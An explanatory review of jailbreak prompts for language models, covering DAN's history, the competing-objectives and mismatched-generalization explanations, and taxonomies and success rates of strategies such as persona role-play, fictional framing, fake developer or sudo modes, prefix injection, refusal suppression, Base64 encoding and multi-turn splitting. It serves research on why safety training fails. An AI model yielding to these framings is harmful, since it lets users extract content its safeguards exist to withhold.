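# Recurring strategies in hand-written jailbreak prompts, and whether automated search rediscovers them

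## What is a jailbreak prompt, and why does safety training leave room for one?

A jailbreak prompt is an input meant to make a language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within weeks people began sharing such prompts online. They have since reused a fairly small set of ideas: they ask the model to play a character, place the request inside a story, claim an authority they do not have, or put the question into an unusual format or language. Since 2023, researchers have also written programs that search for jailbreak prompts. Some of these programs start from random text, and the researchers report that the resulting prompts rely on the same ideas.

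A prompt's *strategy* is the idea behind it, as distinct from its exact wording. The most familiar strategy is *role-play*, in which the user asks the model to play a character, called the *persona*. An invented setting for the request is called a *fictional scenario*.

### How a chat model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model processes and generates text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For example, "injecting" might split into "inject" and "ing". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability of coming next to each token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands. This is the *next-token probability*. Many tokens could plausibly follow "by", but the token after "by inject" is almost certain to be "ing", an example from *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats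 the step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from everything before it, so the first few words of a reply have a large effect on the rest.

In pretraining, developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly but has no particular habit of answering questions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two current safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, they give it malicious requests and reward it for handling them safely.

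On this account, a refusal is a continuation that training has made more probable, and the model has no separate mechanism for refusing. Companies also use other safeguards. Anthropic lists classifiers (AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring alongside safety training, and it uses "jailbreak" broadly for prompts that bypass its safeguards. The narrower sense, a prompt that gets past the model's own training, is the relevant one for most research on strategies.

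### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, trace the word "jailbreak" to software, where hackers reverse-engineer a system and exploit its flaws to gain privileges they were not meant to have. They define a jailbreak as a process that employs "prompt injection", and people have confused the two terms ever since.

A prompt injection is hostile text placed in material that the model reads. For example, someone might plant a line on a web page telling an assistant that summarises the page to forward its user's private messages. The user is the victim of that attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker, and the target is the set of limits that the developer trained into the model. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", distinguished the two by how the application is built.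 His definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. Willison (2024) made the point because he kept seeing people use one term for the other.

Not everyone follows him. The security company Pillar Security notes that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. There is also a borderline case, which Wallace and colleagues call direct prompt injection, where the user's own message tries to override the application developer's instructions. They distinguish this from "content-policy jailbreaks", which try to get harmful material through rewording, fictional role-play or indirection. The distinction matters when reading the evidence, because an attack can hijack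 an assistant's tools without getting the model to write something it would normally refuse.

### From DAN to automated search

The best-known early jailbreak prompt appeared on Reddit in December 2022. It told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona free of the chatbot's restrictions. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) credits the prompt to a user called walkerspider, an electrical engineering student who said it took him about an hour and a half of testing. He had seen other people making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot and wanted a neutral one. Know Your Meme instead credits another user, Seabout, with the first instructional guide, dated 15 December. In a passage from walkerspider's exchange quoted by Slashdot, DAN gives the date as 14 December, but this is weak evidence of when the exchange took place because the chatbot had no access to the date.

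Other users soon built on the prompt. One later version added a points system and threatened DAN with death if it slipped back into its usual manner. As OpenAI adjusted the model, users revised their prompts and shared more of them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts. These came from 803 accounts, most of which shared only one, though 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts.

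When researchers tested the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts had fallen below a 10% success rate, and they inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. The safeguard seems to have caught particular wordings much better than the strategies behind them.

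Automated attacks appeared in 2023. Zou and colleagues published the first gradient-based attack to jailbreak language models, and Zhu and colleagues followed with one that produces readable text. Other researchers used one language model (the *attacker model*) to write prompts against another (the *target*). By 2026, Wallace and colleagues had trained an attacker model with computing power on the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. They trained it mainly to find prompt injections and used it to harden GPT-5.6.

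Reading this work takes a few more terms.

*Token-level search* builds or edits a prompt one token at a time to make a chosen reply more probable. It can do this with or without a *gradient*, which measures how much, and in which direction, a result would change if the input changed slightly. If the gradient indicates that swapping one token for another would make a reply beginning "Sure" more probable, the search tries that swap. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main models.

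*Perplexity* measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and at one in ten thousand it is 10,000. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, while gibberish has high perplexity, so a simple filter can catch many machine-made prompts.

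A *judge* is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. If a model is asked how to make a bomb and explains how to make a bath bomb, a careful judge would not score the attack as a success.

The *attack success rate* is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that the judge counts as harmful.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the judges differ. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that repeat a request in many slightly altered forms, lists its reliance on language models as judges among its limitations, and repeats its analysis of two models with labels from a second judge. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, so their figure rises as the attacker gets more tries. An answer can also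 be harmful in kind but of little use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which some attacks that had a language model rephrase the request reduced the target's ability by over 90%, and finds that this loss is much smaller in more capable models.

### Two explanations from 2023

A model that refuses a plain request may still answer a disguised version of it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and most of the field still uses its vocabulary.

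Wei and colleagues called one failure mode *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can force a choice between these. The paper's main example is *prefix injection*, in which the user tells the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase of eager agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In the text from which the model learned to write, refusals hardly ever follow such an opening, so the most probable continuation is an answer. A related method, *refusal suppression*, sets style rules that exclude apologies, disclaimers and the usual vocabulary of declining. These rules make the model less likely to start a refusal, and once it has begun an answer it tends to continue. Wei and colleagues explain DAN the same way, since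 the prompt combines dense instructions for playing the character with a demand that replies open with the character's name.

The other explanation, *mismatched generalization*, is that pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model has abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. For example, a large model learns Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits that people cannot read at sight, during pretraining. It can follow instructions written in Base64, but the safety data probably contain none, so it responds as it would to any other instruction. Ciphers, unusual output formats and less common languages can get around safety training in the same way.

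The paper tests these ideas by running 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. It uses 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing. The methods used only the models' normal interfaces, without gradients, and the replies were labelled by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer under some of the methods.

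| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| The same, with a plain greeting as the prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Best persona prompt from a sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| Combination of several simple methods | 94% | 81% |
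| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The paired rows are the main evidence. Replacing the eager prefix with a greeting removes most of the effect on GPT-4, so the content of the prefix matters, not just the presence of an extra instruction. Inverting the rules about apologies removes the effect of refusal suppression altogether. But the numbers are small. The drop from 22% to 6% with the greeting is a drop from seven requests to two, and prefix injection had no effect on Claude in either form.

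Wei and colleagues tested the combination in the table on 317 further requests, which they did not look at until they had collected their data. GPT-4 had generated these requests, and both GPT-4 and Claude refused them when asked directly. The combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

Anthropic appears to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and three of the four persona prompts from the sharing site never worked on it. (The paper's text reports zero success for all role-play attacks, but its table gives the fourth prompt 9%.) The training went too far, since Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same personas. Yet it left other strategies open, and each of the 32 harmful requests got through by some other method.

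GPT-4 was vulnerable to requests encoded in Base64 because it could read them, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and 91% of its replies to them were unclear. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They also argued that the conflict of objectives is part of the training itself, since the method used for GPT-4's predecessor included a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. As a remedy, they proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

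The paper also contains an early, minor case of *rediscovery*, in which a search arrives at a known human strategy without being given it. When the researchers let the models devise their own disguises for a request, Claude came up with Base64, and GPT-4 with a Spanish version of leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers and symbols. Rediscovery is a matter of degree, and this case is fairly weak because the researchers had supplied the general idea of disguise and the models found only the particular form.

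### How well the explanations have lasted

GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are long out of date, and nobody would now deploy the models that the percentages above describe, but the vocabulary has lasted much better. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks under the two headings. Kumari's newspaper guide for general readers, in *Explained*, still uses DAN as an example and describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between following instructions and refusing harmful ones.

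The explanations are widely used but not proven. Wei and colleagues said they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, since the models were proprietary. They had also designed most of their attacks from the two principles, so the success of those attacks shows that the principles are useful for designing attacks but doesn't show that they are why safety training fails. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanations a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

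The two categories also overlap. Base64 is the standard example of mismatched generalization, but it works far better when the reply is encoded as well as the request. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the first words of the reply steer the model towards or away from refusing, which is what prefix injection exploits. Fiction can also fit either category, since a story may be a style that safety training never covered or a legitimate-looking task that competes with refusal. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) assigns verse mainly to mismatched generalization and tales to competing objectives, but says that both probably operate at once in practice.

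Some newer experiments test these ideas independently. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful text that breaks off unfinished, using only some kinds of unfinished text. The model became more vulnerable to most of the kinds left out of the training. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns, which fits mismatched generalization well. The training also helped more on complete prompts than on unfinished ones, and the paper suggests that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the pretrained tendency to continue text coherently. This is the same idea as competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) addresses the same question by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the reasoning that the combination falls outside what safety training covered.

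In June 2026 Willison described research on another explanation, "role confusion", in which a model judges which role a stretch of text belongs to partly by the text's style. Rewriting attack texts to look less like the expected format, while keeping their meaning for a human reader, cut average attack success from 61% to 10%. This research is largely about prompt injection, but it suggests that the two explanations from 2023 may not be the only ones.

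### Three claims about machines and people

Zhu and colleagues make three claims about the prompts their search produces, and each needs its own evidence. They report that the prompts have high success rates. They also report that the prompts use strategies common in manual jailbreaks, although the search used no prior knowledge of those strategies. Finally, they remark that the prompts "appear to exploit these two weaknesses", meaning competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

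To show that a search finds prompts that work, researchers must measure success rates with a sound judge and compare them against a control with no attack. To show that the prompts resemble human ones, they must decide what counts as role-play or false authority, apply those definitions to all the output and not only the best examples, and check what human material went into the search. Reading the prompts cannot establish that they work for the same reason as human ones, because that is a claim about the model and not the text.

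Suppose a search finds a prompt that assigns the model a persona and also demands an agreeable opening. The opening alone may be what makes the prompt work, even though a reader will class it as role-play, alongside DAN. The only way to find out is to change one element and keep the other, as Wei and colleagues did when they replaced the eager prefix with a greeting. Similarly, a string of gibberish that makes an agreeable opening more probable may affect the model much as a hand-written prefix does, even though it looks nothing like one.

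## Which strategies recur in jailbreak prompts written by people?

Most jailbreak prompts written by people use one or more of about eight strategies. Several research groups have categorized such prompts since 2023, and their lists overlap heavily, though they differ in length and terminology. The user usually leaves the harmful request mostly unchanged and alters something around it, such as the role assigned to the model or the required format of its answer.

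### Eight families of strategy

In role-play, the persona may be a human, such as a criminal or an amoral adviser, or another AI system. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, call the AI version "virtual AI simulation" and describe three forms: the same model with extra privileges, the same model behaving in the opposite way, and a different, invented model. In each form, the model's new task is to stay in character, and refusing would break character.

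Some prompts place the request in a fictional scenario. Examples from Yu and colleagues include a universe where no law limits anyone's behaviour and a conversation between film characters planning a crime. The answer becomes part of a story, which the model may narrate without playing a character. Liu and colleagues suggest this works because ChatGPT treats its answers as serving only the scene, but this is a guess, since they had no access to the model's internals.

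The user can also claim that the ordinary rules no longer apply, typically by writing that the model is in developer mode, that someone has already jailbroken it, or that it is running under "sudo", the Unix command that gives a program an administrator's powers. Other users claim a rank, such as being the model's boss. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish claiming authority in ordinary sentences from faking it through formatting, for example by making part of a message look like a system instruction.

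In a research or testing pretext, the user says that the answer is for an academic study, or that they want to test how language models handle controversial subjects. The conversation stays in the real world and the model still answers as itself, but the request now has an innocent purpose that might make it acceptable.

One strategy is persuasion, in which users pressure the model to comply. They plead, flatter, threaten, invent deadlines, cite experts who may not exist, or insist that the model has answered the same question before. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) condensed a published catalogue of forty persuasion techniques, with additions from other work, into six kinds, one of which is repeating the instruction until the model complies.

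Some prompts dictate the form of the reply. They tell the model to begin with a particular phrase (prefix injection), forbid it from using common refusal wording (refusal suppression), or demand a rigid template with no room for a refusal. The user can state the request openly because a refusal would break these instructions.

Some users translate, encode or put into code the request or the reply, which changes its form but keeps its meaning. They write in Base64, in deliberate misspellings or in a less common language, or they ask for a reply in Pig Latin. In one prompt from Liu and colleagues' collection, the user puts the question inside a short computer program and asks ChatGPT to guess the output.

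Finally, a user can divide the request into fragments that look harmless separately and ask the model to combine them. The user can also spread the request over several turns, starting with innocent questions and gradually approaching the subject, so that no single message makes the goal obvious. Giarrusso and colleagues group this gradual approach with filling the conversation with invented exchanges in which the model has already complied.

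### How researchers made the lists

Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat, up to April 2023, into ten patterns, which fall into three types. *Pretending* changes the context of the conversation but keeps its purpose. *Attention shifting* changes both, for example by turning a question into a story for the model to continue. *Privilege escalation* attacks the restrictions directly. A single prompt can have several patterns. Because there was no existing classification of jailbreak methods to build on, three of the researchers started from eight patterns in an online guide to prompting and sorted the prompts separately. They then compared results, merged and added categories, and sorted everything again.

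Yu and colleagues studied a larger set of prompts and derived their categories from the prompts themselves. They collected 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord, excluding those that forum users had voted down. Two coders labelled the prompts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The final scheme has ten patterns in four categories, plus a fifth category for prompts that mix strategies.

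A third approach is to ask the people who write the prompts. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in online discussions of attacks. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers first gave the transcripts 265 rough tags, including fictional environments, human persuasion, urgency and escalation. Their final account has 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

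Inie and colleagues describe their categories, which they drew from attackers' accounts of their own thinking, as comparable with those Liu and colleagues drew from finished prompts. This agreement is more informative than the agreement between Liu and Yu, whose material overlapped because both collected prompts from Jailbreak Chat.

In October 2025, Giarrusso and colleagues published a list of seven families of jailbreak strategies. They built it mostly by merging earlier lists, then refined it against new attacks. They had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by hand, allowing several labels per dialogue.

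Damianakis and Psounis based their taxonomy, PIAtlas (October 2026), on a theory of how a model handles an instruction. It has six classes, one for each part of an attack text that a writer could change while keeping the request fixed: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation, and the form of the response. These classes are divided into 34 techniques. PIAtlas covers prompt injections and leaves out dedicated jailbreak collections, but it includes strategies that began in jailbreak research, such as personas and refusal suppression, where attackers also use them for injections.

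Software can also group the prompts. Shen and colleagues clustered their 1,405 jailbreak prompts by text similarity and found 131 groups. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, mined conversations between users and chatbots for jailbreak tactics and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. Nobody had asked these users to attack the chatbots, so they invented or copied the tactics for their own purposes. There are so many clusters because they separate specific tricks that a list of ten patterns would combine.

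### Matching the names

The table matches the eight families to their names in four of the lists. The matches follow Giarrusso and colleagues where they say that one of their categories corresponds to an earlier one, and are otherwise based on the published definitions. A dash means the list has no separate category for the strategy.

| Strategy | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
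|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and persona | Character role play | Defined persona; virtual AI simulation | Role play | Persona |
| Fictional or hypothetical scene | – | Imagined scenario | Fictional framing | Fiction and hypotheticals |
| Special mode or authority | Privilege escalation | Superior mode | Privilege escalation | Scenario framing; authority claim; structural spoofing |
| Research or testing pretext | Research experiment | Research and testing | Benign context framing | Pretext |
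| Persuasion and emotional appeal | – | – | Persuasion | Social engineering |
| Forced output format | Text continuation | Text continuation | Prefix injection; refusal suppression | Output coercion |
| Translation, encoding or code | Translation; program execution | Language translation; program execution | Encoding and obfuscation | Obfuscation |
| Splitting over parts or turns | – | – | Decomposition; incremental poisoning | Fragmentation; commitment |

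Some of the gaps exist because Liu and Yu both studied single prompts that people had posted for others to reuse. A strategy that unfolds over a conversation could hardly appear in such a collection. Liu and colleagues' list lacks fiction for a different reason: they evidently counted fictional scenes under other kinds of pretending, since their own standard example is set in a villain's underground headquarters.

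The matches are approximate. For example, Yu and colleagues' "language translation" means asking for the reply in another language, whereas Damianakis and Psounis's "obfuscation" covers requests written in another language. Damianakis and Psounis would class an order to translate something as a plain instruction. Giarrusso and colleagues mistakenly credit "attention shifting" to Yu and colleagues, but it is one of Liu and colleagues' three types.

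### Which strategies are most common?

Pretending appears in 76 of Liu and colleagues' 78 prompts, and more than three quarters of the prompts use no other strategy. Of the two prompts without pretending, one hides the question in a program and the other asks outright for a developer mode. Privilege escalation appears in 14 prompts and attention shifting in 5. Among more specific patterns, the numbers of attempts in the paper's results imply that 70 prompts use character role-play and 62 use "assumed responsibility", which Giarrusso and colleagues later described as urging the model to think freely and use its own judgement. No other specific pattern appears in more than ten prompts.

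Yu and colleagues' larger collection has a similar distribution. Four in five of its 448 prompts rely mainly on giving the model a role or scenario: 218 (49%) ask it to simulate another AI system, and 141 (31%) use other personas or imagined scenarios. Another 42 specify the structure of the response, 10 disguise the user's intent, and the remaining 37 combine strategies.

Liu and colleagues suggest that pretending is common because it is easy. The user only has to change the context, whereas a translation trick requires two languages and a "sudo" prompt requires some knowledge of computing. This is plausible, but copying also inflates the figures. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept every version of DAN they found, so 218 prompts of one kind may include far fewer that were invented separately. Prompts collected from websites are also skewed towards those that people consider worth posting.

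The students' dialogues in Rome show what people do when they have to attack a model themselves. Giarrusso and colleagues found impersonation or fiction in 696 of the 1,364 dialogues, which is 51% and still the largest share. The other families were:

- goal conflict, which includes forced openings, bans on refusing and orders to ignore earlier rules (46%)
- cognitive overload, which includes distracting tasks and requests broken into pieces (21%)
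- persuasion (18%)
- data poisoning, which includes the gradual approach over several turns (15%)
- encoding and obfuscation (10%)
- privilege escalation (7%)

The shares add up to more than 100% because most dialogues combined techniques. Role-play was the most common technique in these combinations. It appeared 331 times, and in 240 of those the persona was an AI system.

Innocent pretexts were much more common in these dialogues than in the posted prompts. Students used "benign context framing" 51 times on its own and 240 times combined with other strategies, and 36 of the 48 students tried it. Liu and colleagues' results imply only two research-experiment prompts out of 78, and disguised intent accounts for about 2% of Yu and colleagues' collection. The students' category is somewhat broader because it includes requests framed as games, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

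Collections from websites probably undercount disguised-intent prompts, partly because these prompts are short. They average 40 words in Yu and colleagues' data, against 359 for prompts that simulate an AI system. People can easily make up a one-line excuse on the spot, so they have little reason to post one.

The students' figures are limited because they come from one course and one small model. Some of the nine assigned tasks, such as making the model reveal a hidden word, test an application's rules more than safety training. In 110 dialogues the students used no technique, and in 51 they relied mainly on attack strings that earlier automated searches had found.

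Role-play is also much less common in prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and found scenario framing, the class that contains personas and fiction, in 14% of them. It appeared in 4% of a sample of 4,000 templates from a competition to attack a defended email assistant. Attackers in the competition mostly faked the source of their text (76% of templates), obscured it (69%) or gave the model reasons to comply (67%).

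One likely reason for the difference is that people who write injections often want an ordinary action, such as forwarding a message, and only have to make the request look like a legitimate order. A jailbreak writer wants something the model would refuse from anyone, and so has more reason to change the context of the request. Damianakis and Psounis caution that frequencies in the benchmarks reflect what the designers chose to generate and are weak evidence of how dangerous a class is.

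### What role-play prompts contain

The label "role-play" describes a prompt's most visible feature, but such prompts usually contain much else. As groundwork for a visual tool for analysing jailbreak prompts, Feng, Chen and colleagues (*JailbreakLens*, 2024) split Liu and colleagues' prompts into sentences and sorted the sentences by function. The table gives their counts for three of Liu and colleagues' patterns. In the "superior model" pattern, the user invokes a more powerful or privileged AI system.

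| What the sentence does | Character role play | Superior model | Program execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the character | 208 | 107 | 6 |
| Gives tasks or rules | 83 | 51 | 15 |
| Sets the scene | 81 | 64 | 1 |
| Specifies the output | 48 | 18 | 5 |
| Repeats an earlier requirement | 35 | 9 | 1 |
| Holds a place for the question | 34 | 9 | 2 |
| Forbids certain replies | 33 | 21 | 3 |
| Gives a sample exchange | 8 | 2 | 0 |

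In jailbreak prompts that use character role-play, 39% of the sentences describe the character, usually as someone free of ethical constraints and responsibility. In the "assumed responsibility" pattern, half of the sentences describe the character. In prompts that use program execution, sentences that give tasks or rules are the largest group, at 45%.

The smaller rows help explain why these prompts work. Sentences that forbid certain replies are refusal suppression, and sentences that specify the output may fix how the reply begins. Wei and colleagues showed that both strategies work on GPT-4 without a persona. A typical role-play prompt combines the persona with at least one other strategy, so its success could come from either.

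The most effective prompt in Yu and colleagues' collection names the model "AIM" and the person asking the questions "Niccolo Machiavelli", states more than three times that AIM is immoral, unethical or willing to break the law, and insists that AIM never refuses. Changing the names made little difference, but removing either the statements about AIM's character or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half.

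Feng and colleagues used the same prompts as Liu and colleagues, so Feng's counts are not independent evidence that role-play is common. A prompt with several patterns also adds the same sentences to several columns.

### Why the lists differ

The researchers used different sorting criteria. Shen and colleagues' clusters depend on wording, so two prompts that express the same idea in different words can fall in different clusters. Liu and colleagues grouped their patterns by the intention behind the prompt, and Inie and colleagues by the attacker's reasoning. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted by how they think a prompt gets past safety training.

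In text continuation, the user supplies the start of a passage and the model carries on. Three research groups describe much the same kind of prompt but classify it differently. Liu and colleagues call it attention shifting, because the apparent purpose changes from answering a question to writing. Yu and colleagues put it under structured response, because the user has set the form of the reply. Giarrusso and colleagues put text completion under goal conflict and add that it overlaps with cognitive overload.

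Researchers also classify DAN differently. Yu and colleagues treat it as a simulated AI system, Giarrusso and colleagues treat it as a combination of fiction and goal conflict, and Wei and colleagues used it to illustrate competing objectives. Liu and colleagues count "assumed responsibility" as pretending, while Giarrusso and colleagues count it as goal conflict. This is one reason the share of pretending is so much higher in Liu and colleagues' older list.

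One weakness of sorting by mechanism is that the mechanism is usually a hypothesis. The label "cognitive overload" implies that a complicated prompt diverts the model's attention from its safety training, but a reader cannot tell from the prompt whether it does. Damianakis and Psounis try to limit the problem by classifying only features that an annotator can see in the text. Their classification still rests on a simplified account in which a model makes six decisions before acting on an instruction. They present this account as describing the model's behaviour, not its architecture.

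Studies also differ in how they label prompts that combine strategies. Yu and colleagues gave each prompt one category and put mixtures in a category of their own, which makes mixtures look rare, at 8%. Giarrusso and colleagues allowed several labels per dialogue and applied their seven family labels 2,296 times across 1,364 dialogues. PIAtlas labels stretches of text, so an attack can belong to several classes. The median benchmark template uses two classes and three techniques, and only 38% of templates use a single class. If Yu and colleagues had allowed multiple labels, many of the prompts they counted as plain role-play would probably have received others too.

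The attackers' task also affects which strategies they use. Inie and colleagues make this point about HackAPrompt, a large public competition that produced another well-known list of strategies. Contestants almost always had to make the model print the same fixed phrase, which may have led them to strategies that someone seeking forbidden information would not choose.

Damianakis and Psounis made the most systematic comparison, extracting 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. Of these, 779 described how an attack text is built, and all 779 fitted at least one of the six PIAtlas classes. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model.

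This supports the view that there are few basic strategies, but the support is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because the classes are broad and the people who designed them also did the matching. Damianakis and Psounis call the count of six a heuristic approximation and say that merging persuasion with scenario framing would also make sense.

### Copying and reinvention

A strategy can recur because many people think of it independently or because they copy it from each other. Copying was common. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues estimated that the active community was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who took up each other's ideas and played with them as improvising actors do. The interviewees also readily credited others for prompts they had adapted.

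Yu and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish between the two explanations. They asked 92 people, half of whom rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak prompt was but showed no examples, and told participants not to communicate with each other. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

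Most of the experts, 41 of them, adapted existing prompts, often keeping familiar names such as DAN. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and every such request failed. About half of the novices then tried small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. But novices also came up with strategies that resembled existing ones, such as disguised intent, and their versions were more varied than the experts'.

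One version was new to the researchers, who named it "protective imperative". The user claims that answering will keep someone safe, for example because the user is under threat, or because people need realistic examples to recognise fake news. After the session, one participant also suggested moving step by step from a harmless question to the real one. Yu and colleagues' list of patterns omits this multi-turn strategy, which failed when they briefly tried it. When participants asked ChatGPT for excuses or imaginary settings to use in a prompt, some of its suggestions were already in circulation.

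The experiment does not fully rule out copying. All the participants had used ChatGPT before, and someone who scores 5 out of 10 may well have seen a DAN prompt. The researchers who coded the attempts had also just built a taxonomy of existing strategies, which may have made them quicker to see those strategies in new prompts. Still, the variety of the novices' prompts is hard to explain by copying alone, and it suggests that people readily think of cover stories and role-play after seeing a plain request fail. An automated search that arrives at the same strategies has therefore found ones that people can discover without much expertise.

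## How well do role-play, personas and fiction work on language models?

In published tests, role-play prompts have drawn harmful answers from language models at rates between about 15% and almost 90%. They tend to succeed more often than prompts that only change how the request is written, for example by encoding it. But the rates depend at least as much on the model, the request, the rest of the prompt and the judge as on the use of role-play. Most of the studies put personas and fiction in a single category, so there is much less evidence about fiction alone.

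### Early tests on ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues combined each of their 78 prompts with 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policy disallowed. They tried every combination five times on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and judged the answers by hand. Neither model refused questions about two of the uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, even without a jailbreak prompt, so a quarter of all attempts succeeded regardless of the prompt. The last column of the table excludes those two uses. The rates appear to describe GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, since the number of attempts matches tests on one model and the prompts succeeded less often on GPT-4.

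| Pattern | Prompts | Success, all eight uses | Success, six restricted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaking | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | 62 | 88.0% | 84.1% |
| Character role play | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Sudo mode | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
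| Logical reasoning | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

The order of the patterns means little because half of them have only two prompts each, and a prompt counts under every pattern it uses. Most of the "superior model" prompts, for example, probably count as role-play too. Program execution had a low rate because ChatGPT sometimes explained what the program did without answering the question inside it.

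The effect of the prompts as a whole is much clearer. On fraud, privacy, illegal activity and adult content, GPT-4 answered 6 of 100 plain questions, against 71% of those wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. Across all eight uses, GPT-4's success count comes to 74.6%. (The paper's text gives 87.2%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

Success rates differed widely between versions of DAN. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI had started to block the older wordings.

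Yu and colleagues found much lower rates. They tested their 448 prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, drawing on 161 harmful requests, and had trained annotators grade each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer). Anything above 0 counted as a success. The average rates were:

- combinations of strategies: 29%
- simulating another AI system: 27%
- other personas and imagined scenarios: 24%
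- disguised intent: 21%
- a prescribed structure for the response: 20%

The best and worst categories are nine percentage points apart, while the standard deviation within each category is about 40 points. Knowing that a prompt uses role-play therefore does little to predict whether it will work. The subject of the request mattered more. Personas and imagined scenarios succeeded 35% of the time on misinformation and 12% of the time on explicit content.

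Yu and colleagues defined success generously, so their definition cannot explain why their rates are so far below Liu and colleagues'. It is more likely that the rates differ because OpenAI changed its models between the two studies and because the older test included two unrestricted uses.

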